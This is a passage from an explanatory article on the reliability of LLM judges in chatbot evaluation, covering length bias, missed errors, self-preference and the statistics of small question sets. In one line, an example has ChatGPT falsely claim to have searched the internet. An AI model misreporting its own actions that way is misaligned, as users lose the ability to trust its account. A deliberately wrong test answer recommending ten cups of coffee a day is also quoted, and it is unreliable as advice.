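| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | +0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

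A taste of +1 means that a judge picks the more elaborate of two equally good answers σ(1), or 73%, of the time. Five inexpensive but competent judges had tastes of about +1 or more, and correcting for them helped a great deal. The stronger judges found all the best answers without the correction. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to prefer terse answers, the correction made the results slightly worse.

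Xu and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the bias as absent in frontier models. They tested those models on only one to three pools each, and a preference of +0.46 would still make the elaborate answer win 61% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably did so well because strong models can easily spot false statements. When neither answer contains a clear error, a mild preference for elaboration could decide the comparison.

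### Why more comparisons don't help

It may seem that enough verdicts would reveal how much a judge likes elaboration. Xu and colleagues prove that they can't if each answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length or style. In their model, the judge prefers answer a to answer b with probability

σ(θ(a) − θ(b) + c × (x(a) − x(b)) + κ)

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's taste for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the first position. Now lower c by some amount and raise the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount. The two changes cancel, so every predicted probability stays exactly as it was.

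Suppose the judge compares a terse answer, A, and two elaborate ones, B and C, many times in both orders, and its verdicts fit apparent scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Each row below fits these verdicts perfectly.

| Assumed taste for elaboration | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | A and C |
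| 3 | 0 | −2 | −1 | A |

More comparisons would measure the apparent scores more precisely, but they wouldn't favour one row over another. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts and found that even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c. The position preference κ doesn't have this problem because an evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders.

Statistical software will still print an estimate of c, but only by adding an assumption, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated. This was true by design in the fifteen-judge test, so the tastes in that table are meaningful. Length-controlled AlpacaEval avoids the exact tie between explanations by giving each chatbot one overall advantage instead of a separate quality for every answer. It then has to assume that, after allowing for the difficulty of the question, a chatbot's longer answers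 aren't also its better ones. That assumption can't be tested using the judge's verdicts.

To measure c directly, one can show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality θ, so quality cancels out of the comparison. Xu and colleagues built their pools this way and were able to identify c, more precisely with larger pools. The method works only if the rewriting doesn't change the quality, for example by making the elaborate version clearer or introducing a mistake.

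### Checks for an evaluator

The easiest check is to report each chatbot's average answer length and the share of questions on which it wrote the longer answer. The next step is to split the win rate by which answer was longer. Suppose chatbot A wins 50 of 80 questions, or 62.5%. It wins 42 of the 60 on which its answer is longer (70%) and 8 of the 20 on which it is shorter (40%). Weighting the two groups equally gives a win rate of 55%. The gap between 70% and 40% may indicate a length bias but doesn't prove one, since A may write longer answers to questions it can answer better. The smaller group's win rate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 61%.

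A second check is to compare answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues do this with AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that has reference answers of several lengths and compares each chatbot answer with the reference closest to it in length. They tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after training on human preferences. The training raised the win rate on both AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca, but by more on AlpacaEval, so some of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. An evaluator comparing only two chatbots can keep just the questions on which their answers differ in length by less than, say, 20%, though this may leave very few of the original 80. Asking both chatbots for answers of about 150 words keeps all the questions, but it tests how well they write to a limit, which may not be how people use them.

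The most direct check is to write longer versions of some of the chatbots' real answers without adding information, then have the judge compare each padded copy with the original in both orders. The judge and prompt should be the same as in the main evaluation. The padding should sound substantial, because repetition alone often doesn't mislead judges, and a person should read the copies to make sure they add no facts or errors. A few copies shortened by removing real content will show whether the judge still prefers the longer answer when the extra length is useful. The number of copies also matters, because even if the judge preferred none of 23 padded copies, its true failure rate could be as high as 15%.

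If the judge does prefer the padded copies, a length correction may help, but checking whether it does requires a sample of trusted labels. Xu and colleagues suggest applying the correction only if the corrected results agree with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. With ten or more labelled pairs, this rule never led to a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But even with 40 labelled pairs, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading the judge.

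## When the judge misses errors or favours its own style

A judge unaffected by the order and length of answers can still give high marks to a wrong answer or favour answers written in its own style. Swapping the order of answers and scoring them repeatedly don't remove either problem.

### Wrong maths answers that GPT-4 approved

LMSYS warned at Vicuna's release that GPT-4 judged coding and maths answers poorly, and Zheng and colleagues later tested its judging of maths. They had GPT-4 compare LLaMA-13B's and Vicuna-13B's answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders, and counted a failure whenever it called an incorrect answer correct. With the default verdict prompt, GPT-4 failed in 14 of the 20 judgements.

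In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The total is $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 first judged $295 correct. It then worked out $100, $90 and $90 for the three kinds of book, but added them up to $295. When asked the same question with no chatbot answers in the prompt, it got $280.

GPT-4 could therefore do the sum, and the wrong total in the prompt seems to have caused its mistake. It generates each token based on all the text so far, which by then included both the chatbot's $295 and GPT-4's own statement that $295 was right.

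Comparing two answers doesn't reveal when both chatbots make the same mistake. One logic question stated that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, then asked whether bananas cost more than both other fruits. Both chatbots wrongly said no. GPT-4 solved the problem correctly by itself, but as a judge it called both answers accurate and preferred the clearer one.

Zheng and colleagues first tried telling GPT-4 to solve each question before grading, which cut the failures to 6 in 20. But the chatbots' answers were still in the prompt, and GPT-4 sometimes copied from them. For example, two chatbots had to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One correctly answered 19, while the other found that the integers run from −14 to 4 but miscounted them as 20. GPT-4's supposedly independent solution repeated the second chatbot's steps, including the miscount, and GPT-4 then marked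 19 as wrong.

The best remedy was to have GPT-4 solve the question in a separate call, without seeing the chatbots' answers, and then include its solution in the judging prompt as a reference. GPT-4 then failed 3 times in 20. The drop from 14 failures to 3 is large enough to take seriously even with ten questions, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The Vicuna maths prompt resembles the weaker remedy, since GPT-4 solves the problem while it can see both answers.

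A reference solution takes one extra call per question, and an evaluator can reuse it for every pair of chatbots. It has to be right, because a false solution more than tripled DeepSeek-V3.2's marking errors on physics questions. If GPT-4 can't reliably solve a problem, a person should write or check the reference.

### Fluent answers with false content

Most of the Vicuna questions have no single correct answer, but answers to them can still contain factual errors. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how much such errors affect GPT-4's judgments. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to 40 of the questions, some with deliberate factual errors and some with spelling or grammar mistakes, at lengths of about 100 and 50 words. After checking and editing the answers by hand, they had GPT-4 compare every pair of answers to the same question in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons.

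They turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of the time. The table shows six of the 12 kinds. For the last column, GPT-4 judged only accuracy.

| Kind of answer | Experts, overall | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1162 | 1482 | 1200 |
| One minor factual error | 1137 | 1415 | 1120 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1024 | 1206 | 993 |
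| Correct, half the length | 1029 | 1096 | 1158 |
| Several major factual errors | 892 | 861 | 794 |
| No factual errors, poor grammar | 1108 | 771 | 1018 |

GPT-4 did notice errors, since it gave lower ratings to answers with worse ones. But a single invented name or number lowered an answer's rating by only 67 points, so the correct version would win about 60% of the time. GPT-4 also rated answers with several minor errors above correct answers half as long, and answers with major errors above accurate answers in poor English. One of the answers with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

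GPT-4 wrote all these answers, but Claude-1 ranked both pairs the same way, so GPT-4's authorship doesn't explain the result. The experts rated the accurate answers in poor English far above those with major errors. They judged only 200 of the comparisons, so their ratings are rough.

In some of its explanations, GPT-4 identified the factual errors but gave them too little weight, and still preferred the flawed answer to a short correct one. The prompt, like Vicuna's, didn't tell GPT-4 how much accuracy should count.

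When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy in a separate query, both odd rankings reversed. The evaluator then has to decide how to weigh accuracy against helpfulness and language, but that is better than leaving the choice to GPT-4.

Whole models can also produce fluent answers with false content. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA and the older GPT-2 on conversations with ChatGPT, many of them from ShareGPT, which also supplied Vicuna's training data. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

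On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13B model's score fell from 20 before this training to 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match and could penalise a model that has learned to answer conversationally. Even so, the results showed no sign of the factual knowledge that the crowdworkers' ratings might suggest.

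The training had taught the models to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the model with the most training data 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. Between the same two models, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

GPT-4 also judged the models, and its ratings showed the same trends as the crowdworkers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Its ratings partly reflected ability, since they rose when Gudibande and colleagues used larger base models, which also did better on the factual tests. But GPT-4 doesn't seem to have been much better than hurried crowdworkers at recognising weak answers written in a confident style.

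### Newer judges on correctness and formatting

Judges from 2025 and 2026 vary a lot in accuracy on pairs with a checkable answer. The strongest judges tested by Xu and colleagues always identified the answer without a false statement, but some cheaper ones missed up to half of these answers. In Soumik's tests, GPT-4o got about a quarter of the LLMBar pairs wrong.

Marking one answer at a time can be harder, because the judge has no better answer to compare it with. *IA como juez* (Blanco, 2026) describes an informal test in which ten models marked answers that a program had already checked. The models accepted 160 of 400 wrong answers (40%). Whether the judge could solve the problem itself mattered most. This only partly fits the MT-Bench maths examples, since GPT-4 could solve those problems.

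Formatting still influences newer judges. Soumik compared answers in plain prose with versions of the same content in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. Soumik scored each judge by subtracting the share of pairs in which it preferred prose from the share in which it preferred markdown. The score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

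However, presentation can still affect GPT-4o's judgments. In a 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases after researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. Such a rewrite may also make an answer seem to cover more, an effect Soumik's formatting test tried to avoid.

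### Whether judges favour their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Zheng and colleagues looked for it by comparing each model's win rate under different model judges with its win rate under human judges, leaving out ties. GPT-4's win rate was about 10 percentage points higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself.

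They drew no conclusion from this because they had little data and the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test would need the same answer in two models' styles, but they saw no easy way to restyle an answer without changing its quality.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues use trusted "gold" judgements to estimate an answer's actual quality, so that they don't count it as bias when a judge gives its own good answers high scores. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) add that some earlier studies wrongly assumed that people and models use a rating scale in the same way.

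A judge's inability to spot errors is also easy to mistake for self-preference. A model that answers a question wrongly will probably misjudge other answers to it too, and may choose its own wrong answer because it misses the error. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, estimate that accounting for this could reduce the error in measurements of self-preference by 89.6%. One check is to test whether the judge also accepts the same wrong answer from another model.

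There is some evidence that self-preference is real. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own writing, and self-preference rose and fell with that ability. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a mechanism that doesn't require recognition but could operate alongside it: two copies of a model tend to give the same answer to a subjective question, so one is likely to approve what the other wrote.

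Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced judges' bias toward their own answers by replacing a few words with synonyms, but found that paraphrasing the whole answer could reverse the effect. Disguising an answer's author is therefore unreliable, and so is choosing a more capable judge. Yang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on pairs of equal quality and found that the stronger ones were often no less biased. Having the judge assess several qualities separately cut the bias by 31.5% on average.

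Self-preference also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found little or no self-preference when four models revised texts to meet instructions that could be checked. In the marking test Blanco describes, eight of the ten judges did not favour their own errors. The other two, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, accepted 42% and 38% of their own planted errors, while other judges accepted 12%.

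In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. For example, if voters chose a model's answer in 40 of 100 comparisons, a 70% increase would mean that the model chose it in 68. According to *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), the analysis used twelve judges and 1,460 English conversations with human votes. Most of the judges favoured both their own responses and those of related models. They also agreed with one another far more often than with the voters, so some of the gap may come from preferences that all the judges share.

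Han and Kim's results show how much this matters. Five judges compared answers from nine older models in 4,000 Arena conversations, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The first three columns of figures show how many percentage points each judge added to the win rate of a company's models, compared with human votes. The last column is the judge's figure for its own company minus its average for the other four.

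| Judge | Anthropic models | Google models | OpenAI models | Own company minus the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | +12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −13.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | +19.3 |

Three of the five judges seem to favour their own company's models, but the last column exaggerates this because the other companies include Mistral and Alibaba, whose models every judge rated lower than people did. Claude Opus 5.5 raised Google's models almost as much as Anthropic's, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised Google's more. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that ran with its reasoning switched off, strongly favoured Anthropic's models. The judges' ratings clearly differ from the voters', but favouring their own company explains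 only part of the difference. The votes also don't show whether the judges or the voters were right.

### Models trained on ChatGPT's answers

If GPT-4 prefers a familiar style, it may also favour models trained on its own output or that of related models. Zheng and colleagues selected about 3,000 conversations from those with several turns written by GPT-4, and trained a small Vicuna model on them. GPT-4 gave this model 5.95 points out of ten and gave 6.00 to another version trained on 77 times as much text. Yet the larger dataset raised the score on the MMLU exam from 37.3 to 47.1.

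GPT-4's scores therefore barely reflected a gain of almost ten points in exam knowledge. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly, and note that people largely like it too. The comparison can't show whether GPT-4 favours its own style or clear, helpful answers in general. The larger dataset may also have included worse conversations that lowered the score of the model trained on it.

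The original Vicuna also learned from ChatGPT conversations, so both faults could have affected its results. A preference for ChatGPT's style would largely cancel out in the comparison with ChatGPT, because both chatbots have that style. Missed errors wouldn't cancel out if Vicuna made more of them, so they may have inflated its relative score of 92%, even though position bias probably lowered it. Bard came from a different company, Google, so Vicuna may also have benefited from a style closer to GPT-4's in that comparison. Vicuna scored only 8.5 points less than Bard over 80 questions, and a small bonus for style would be enough to hide a larger gap.

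An evaluator can also test a model trained on a stronger model's answers with factual questions that have known answers, and have a program mark them. If the training raises the scores GPT-4 gives it but leaves the factual score unchanged, much of the improvement is probably in how the model writes.

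## How much 20 or 80 questions can show, and what "unseen category" means

Eighty questions make a small test, and some studies use only part of it. In *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, Zhang and colleagues tested a model on 20 Vicuna questions from categories they called unseen, meaning the model's training data had no category of that name. They concluded that their training method helps a model with new kinds of task. They published their totals, so a reader can check how far 20 questions support that conclusion.

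### The Shepherd-7B test

The study is about *federated learning*, in which many people or organisations train one model without sharing their data. A server sends the model to some of the participants, called clients. Each client trains it on private data and returns only the changes to the model. The server averages these changes and starts another round. A hospital or company could therefore help train a chatbot without revealing its records.

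Zhang and colleagues simulated this with Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions and responses written by employees of the software company Databricks. They divided Dolly among 100 imaginary clients and trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for 20 rounds, with five randomly chosen clients in each. They called the result Shepherd-7B.

They compared it with five other versions of the same LLaMA. One was untuned, and another, the centralised model, was trained on all of Dolly. The other three were each trained on a single client's data: brainstorming for Local-1, questions about a supplied text for Local-2, and classification and brainstorming for Local-3. Each model answered each question once, and GPT-4 scored every pair of answers three times.

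| Opponent | Opponent's total | Shepherd-7B's total | Shepherd-7B's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised model | 142.2 | 130.7 | 92% |
| LLaMA, no tuning | 114.0 | 131.7 | 116% |
| Local-1 | 120.0 | 131.0 | 109% |
| Local-2 | 116.1 | 129.0 | 111% |
| Local-3 | 121.3 | 131.8 | 109% |

Zhang and colleagues call these figures averaged scores, but scores out of ten can't average 130. They are probably sums over the 20 questions, with the three scores for each question averaged first. That would give the models between 5.7 and 7.1 points per question, about what GPT-4 usually awards. The rest of the arithmetic here depends on this inference.

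The study does not mention swapping the order of the answers, and it gives no interval for any of the five results. Answer order can change a relative score by as much as these gaps. The table lists the opponent's score first each time. If the prompt used the same order, GPT-4's bias toward the first answer probably worked against Shepherd-7B and made its leads look smaller than they were.

### How much the 20 differences may vary

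Dividing each gap by 20 gives Shepherd-7B's mean lead per question. Whether chance could explain a lead depends on the standard deviation of the 20 per-question differences. The study doesn't report this, but we can calculate how small it would have to be for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The 95% interval excludes zero if the lead is larger than 2.09 × SD/√20, where SD is the standard deviation of the 20 differences. The multiplier is 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96 because 20 differences give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The lead over LLaMA is 0.885 points, so SD must be below 0.885 × √20/2.09, or about 1.9 points, for the interval to exclude zero.

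| Opponent | Shepherd-7B's mean lead | SD must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised model | −0.575 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA, no tuning | 0.885 | 1.9 |
| Local-1 | 0.550 | 1.2 |
| Local-2 | 0.645 | 1.4 |
| Local-3 | 0.525 | 1.1 |

GPT-4's published scores for LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-13B give some idea of what to expect, since Alpaca is also a tuned version of LLaMA. Over all 80 Vicuna questions, Alpaca leads by exactly 1 point on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.3. Scoring each pair three times would reduce the standard deviation only slightly, to perhaps 2.2. At 2.2, the interval for Shepherd-7B's lead runs from about −0.1 to 1.9 over LLaMA and from −0.5 to 1.6 over Local-3, so both intervals include zero.

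The true standard deviations could be smaller, especially between two tuned models. One of the 20 questions is what would have happened if Isaac Newton had focused on biology. The centralised model's answer is Shepherd-7B's answer word for word, followed by two more sentences. GPT-4 may well give such similar answers nearly the same score. The standard deviation also varies with the type of question. Between LLaMA and Alpaca, it is 0.5 on the ten counterfactual ("what if") questions and 2.5 on the ten Fermi problems.

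The gap between Shepherd-7B and Local-3 is only 10.5 points, so a nine-point margin on one question, like LLaMA's over Alpaca on a maths question, could account for most of it. The result also depends on which questions are chosen. If an evaluator drew 20 of the 80 Vicuna questions at random, Alpaca's mean lead over LLaMA would fall between about 0.1 points, almost a tie, and 1.9 points in 95% of draws.

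Shepherd-7B's own total ranged only from 129.0 to 131.8 across comparisons. This suggests that GPT-4 scored it consistently, but GPT-4 was scoring the same 20 answers each time, so the narrow range doesn't show how Shepherd-7B would do on 20 other questions.

### A second check, from intervals on 80 questions

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) scored Guanaco and about 20 other chatbots against ChatGPT on the full Vicuna set, in both orders. *QLoRA*, their paper on a method for tuning large models on a single graphics card, gives 95% intervals that extend 2.6 to 5.4 percentage points on either side of the relative score, with most between 4 and 5.

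A test with a quarter of the questions has confidence intervals twice as wide, so 4 to 5 points on 80 questions become 8 to 10 points on 20.

QLoRA's margin of error can't be compared directly with Shepherd-7B's 9% lead over Local-3, because the percentages have different bases. QLoRA's are shares of ChatGPT's score, which averaged about 8.7 points per question in the Vicuna release, so a margin of 8 to 10% is 0.7 to 0.87 points. Shepherd-7B's lead of 0.885 points over LLaMA is slightly larger than this margin, while its leads of 0.525 to 0.645 over the local models are smaller than even the low end.

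This check assumes that ChatGPT scored about as well in QLoRA as in the Vicuna release, and that scores varied as much from question to question as they did for Shepherd-7B and its opponents. It also assumes that three repeats in one order are no noisier than one score in each order. These assumptions are rough, but the result is close to the first check's. The lead over LLaMA is borderline, and the other gaps could easily be due to chance.

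With 80 questions, QLoRA's confidence intervals are narrow enough to separate Guanaco 65B (99.3% of ChatGPT's score) from Alpaca 13B (69.4%), but not from ChatGPT, Bard (94.8%) or Guanaco 33B (97.8%).

Dettmers and colleagues call these intervals very wide and prefer Elo ratings calculated from verdicts. Their Elo ratings have intervals of only ±1 point. An Elo rating depends on the order in which the matches are processed, and they calculated the ±1 by processing the same verdicts in 10,000 random orders. It therefore covers only the effect of that order, not how much the ratings would change with different questions.

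Another set of ratings used 953 user messages from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. ChatGPT's rating rose from 966 to 1015, which moved it from fifth place to second, and Vicuna-13B's fell from 974 to 936. These changes of 49 and 38 points are far larger than the ratings' ±1 margins would suggest.

### Counting wins instead

An evaluator who prefers verdicts can count wins, which makes the uncertainty easier to calculate because it depends only on the number of wins and questions. For example, if chatbot A wins 14 of 20 questions with no ties, its win rate is 70%.

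The usual formula for the standard error of a share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n the number of questions. For 14 wins in 20 questions, it gives 0.10 and a 95% interval from 50% to 90%. The formula works badly in small tests. If A won all 20 questions, the standard error would be zero and the interval would contain only 100%. With 19 wins, the interval would extend to 105%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew, and checked how often such intervals contained it. With 100 questions, only 92.5% of the 95% intervals did. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also contained the true accuracy too rarely in small tests.

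A drop from 95% to 92.5% would rarely change anyone's conclusion, but the problem is worse with fewer questions, and better formulas are just as easy to use. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For w wins in n questions, the 95% Wilson interval is

(w + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(w(n − w)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

For 14 wins in 20, the 95% Wilson interval for the win rate runs from 48% to 85%, so chatbot A could be much better than its opponent or only equally good. For 20 wins in 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%, which is sensible because the chatbot could still lose on other questions.

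A significance test leads to the same conclusion. If two chatbots were equally good, one or the other would win at least 14 of 20 questions about 12% of the time, and at least 15 about 4% of the time. A therefore needs 15 wins to get below the conventional 5% significance threshold. With 80 questions, it needs 50 wins, or 62.5%.

Even a chatbot that is really better will often fall short of these thresholds:

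| True win rate | Chance of at least 15 wins in 20 | Chance of at least 50 wins in 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 37% |
| 70% | 42% | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | Almost 100% |

With 20 questions, a chatbot that would beat its opponent 70% of the time in the long run has less than an even chance of showing that it is better. Ties make this worse. If chatbot A wins ten, loses four and ties six, only 14 results are decisive, and A would need to win 12 of them to show that it is better.

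With so few questions, a test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that two chatbots are equal. Published significant results will also tend to overstate the better chatbot's lead. For example, a chatbot with a true win rate of 60% reaches significance on 20 questions only if it wins at least 75% of them.

### How many questions to plan for

It is better to work out the number of questions before the test. Miller gives a formula that, for one score per question and the usual settings, simplifies to

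n = 7.85 × SD² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest true lead the evaluator wants to detect. The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

With a standard deviation of 2.2 points, an evaluator would need about 50 questions to detect a lead of 0.885 points, like Shepherd-7B's over LLaMA, and about 140 to detect one of 0.525 points, like its lead over Local-3. Halving the lead quadruples the number of questions needed, so detecting a lead of 0.25 points would take about 600.

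By the same formula, the smallest lead a test can reliably detect is about 1.4 points with 20 questions and about 0.7 with 80. The gap between ChatGPT and Vicuna in the original release was 0.69 points per question, so the full set of 80 questions was just about large enough to detect it.

In Miller's example, which uses scores between 0 and 1, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Writing that many by hand is a lot of work. An evaluator who only wants to know whether tuning made a clear improvement needs fewer, but someone choosing between two good chatbots may need that many.

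The advice from Miller and from Bowyer and colleagues is compatible, because Miller's simple formulas suit large tests and the Wilson interval suits win counts in small ones. The Wilson formula doesn't apply to scores from 1 to 10, which aren't right-or-wrong results. For a small test with scores, the multiplier of 2.09 used above for 20 questions is reasonable. Publishing the score for every question is better still, because anyone could then calculate an interval and see whether one or two answers account for the whole lead.

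### Which of the claims hold up

Zhang and colleagues write that Shepherd-7B "significantly surpasses" untuned LLaMA, but they report no significance test, and the 20 questions alone leave some doubt. Shepherd-7B is still very likely better, because many other studies have found that instruction tuning improves a model's replies, and this test adds a little to that already strong evidence.

The claim that Shepherd-7B beats the local models is weaker. Shepherd-7B leads in all three comparisons, which is mildly encouraging, but the results are not independent. Every comparison uses the same 20 Shepherd-7B answers, so if those happened to be unusually good, all three leads would be inflated.

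Even if the leads are real, they may not come from the variety of instructions that federated learning makes available, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Shepherd-7B also trained on far more data. If the 15,000 Dolly examples were divided evenly, each client would have about 150. A local model trained on its client's examples once, which at 32 examples per update comes to about five small updates. Shepherd-7B's training included 100 such passes over a client's examples. The portions actually varied in size, but on average Shepherd-7B processed about 100 times as many examples as a local model.

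A fairer test of variety would hold the amount of data constant, for example by comparing a model trained on 3,000 mixed examples with one trained on 3,000 classification examples. Zhang and colleagues mention that federated learning provides more data as well as more variety, but their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. This matters for the claim that diversity itself helps with unseen tasks, though it hardly matters to a client with little data, which would get both benefits by joining.

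The defeat by the centralised model is no more certain than the wins over the local ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute it partly to differences between clients' data, which could lead their models to learn conflicting things. This is plausible, but a gap of 0.575 points on 20 questions may just be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also present individual examples. In one, Shepherd-7B correctly identified which of two instruments, the binzasara and the Calabrian lira, is string and which is percussion, while ChatGPT called both stringed instruments and claimed to have searched the internet. They take this as further evidence for the value of varied instructions, but guessing would give the right answer half the time, because the question implies that one instrument is string and the other percussion.

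### One answer and one training run

The interval allows for luck in the models' single answers, because that luck adds to the scatter of the differences. It leaves out luck in training, which affects all 20 answers together. Zhang and colleagues started the added weights at random values and chose the clients for each round at random, so training Shepherd-7B again would produce a somewhat different model, perhaps half a point better or worse on average. Adding questions wouldn't make the interval include this variation, because Shepherd-7B's answers would still come from a single training run.

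With enough questions, the test could show only that this particular Shepherd-7B is better than this particular Local-3. To show that federated training usually produces better models, an evaluator would have to train several models each way and compare the averages. The study also compares local models from only three of the 100 clients, which is a small sample.

### What "unseen" covers

Dolly has eight categories: brainstorming, classification, closed question answering (about a supplied text), open question answering, general question answering, information extraction, summarisation and creative writing. The Vicuna set uses different labels, so almost any Vicuna question belongs to an "unseen category" if we compare only category names.

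The published Vicuna file has nine labels for the group's eight categories because it labels coding and maths separately, though they form one category of ten questions. The choice of the most similar Dolly categories in the third column below is a judgement. The last column shows how many more points per question GPT-4 gave Alpaca than LLaMA.

| Vicuna category | Questions | Closest Dolly categories | Alpaca's mean lead over LLaMA |
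|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 10 | General and open questions | 0.50 |
| Knowledge | 10 | Open questions | 0.70 |
| Roleplay | 10 | Creative writing | 1.40 |
| Common sense | 10 | General questions, brainstorming | 0.95 |
| Fermi | 10 | No close match | 0.00 |
| Counterfactual | 10 | Brainstorming | 1.60 |
| Coding | 7 | No close match | 1.71 |
| Maths | 3 | No close match | −3.33 |
| Writing | 10 | Creative writing | 2.65 |

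Some of these categories have new names but contain familiar kinds of questions. Dolly includes a question about how to make work meetings more efficient, and the Vicuna set includes one about how to increase productivity when working from home. A model that has learned to answer the first with a list of practical tips will probably do the same for the second.

Zhang and colleagues give counterfactual, Fermi and maths questions as examples of their unseen categories, and these are better choices. But they point out that counterfactual questions resemble brainstorming, because both involve thinking creatively about hypothetical situations. They also say that counterfactual questions require understanding past events, which brainstorming often doesn't. Both points seem right, so "unseen" is a matter of degree.

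Dolly also contains some maths. One of its instructions is to work out how many rabbits and ducks there are if they have 25 heads and 88 feet between them. A category label describes the main purpose of an example, so a few examples of something else can easily go unnoticed.

The labels also describe only the tuning data. LLaMA had already been trained on a huge amount of internet text, which must have included maths problems and speculation about history. Tuning may have taught Shepherd-7B to answer directly and then stop, which helps with every kind of question. The transcripts of the Newton question fit this explanation, because Local-3's answer would have been better if it had stopped at the right point. It went from the claim that Newton might have discovered that living things are made of carbon to coal and natural gas, and then to new questions that the model generated itself.

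The similarity between a model's tuning data and the test questions matters more than category labels. In QLoRA, Dettmers and colleagues tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on several datasets. The version tuned on FLAN v2, a collection of academic tasks, scored 51.4% on the MMLU exam, while the version tuned on Chip2, a collection closer to chatbot conversations, scored 41.6%. On the Vicuna questions, the Chip2 version did better, reaching 59.5% of ChatGPT's score against 47.0% for the FLAN v2 version. They conclude that a model's score probably depends on this similarity.

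QLoRA also checked whether any Vicuna questions appeared in Guanaco's training data, using software to find near-identical text and a manual review of the closest matches, and found no overlap. This is useful for finding copied questions, but it would miss the similarity between the questions about meetings and working from home. An evaluator who wants to claim that a category is unseen should also search the training data for examples that call for the same skill, and read some of them.

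A stronger design would be to train one model on all of Dolly and another on all of it except the summarisation examples, then test both on new summarisation tasks. Repeating this for each category would show how much a category's own examples help with it and how much a model learns from the other categories. The Shepherd-7B test has no seen categories for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped with unfamiliar tasks in particular or improved the model's answers in general.

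### Why more questions from the same categories don't help

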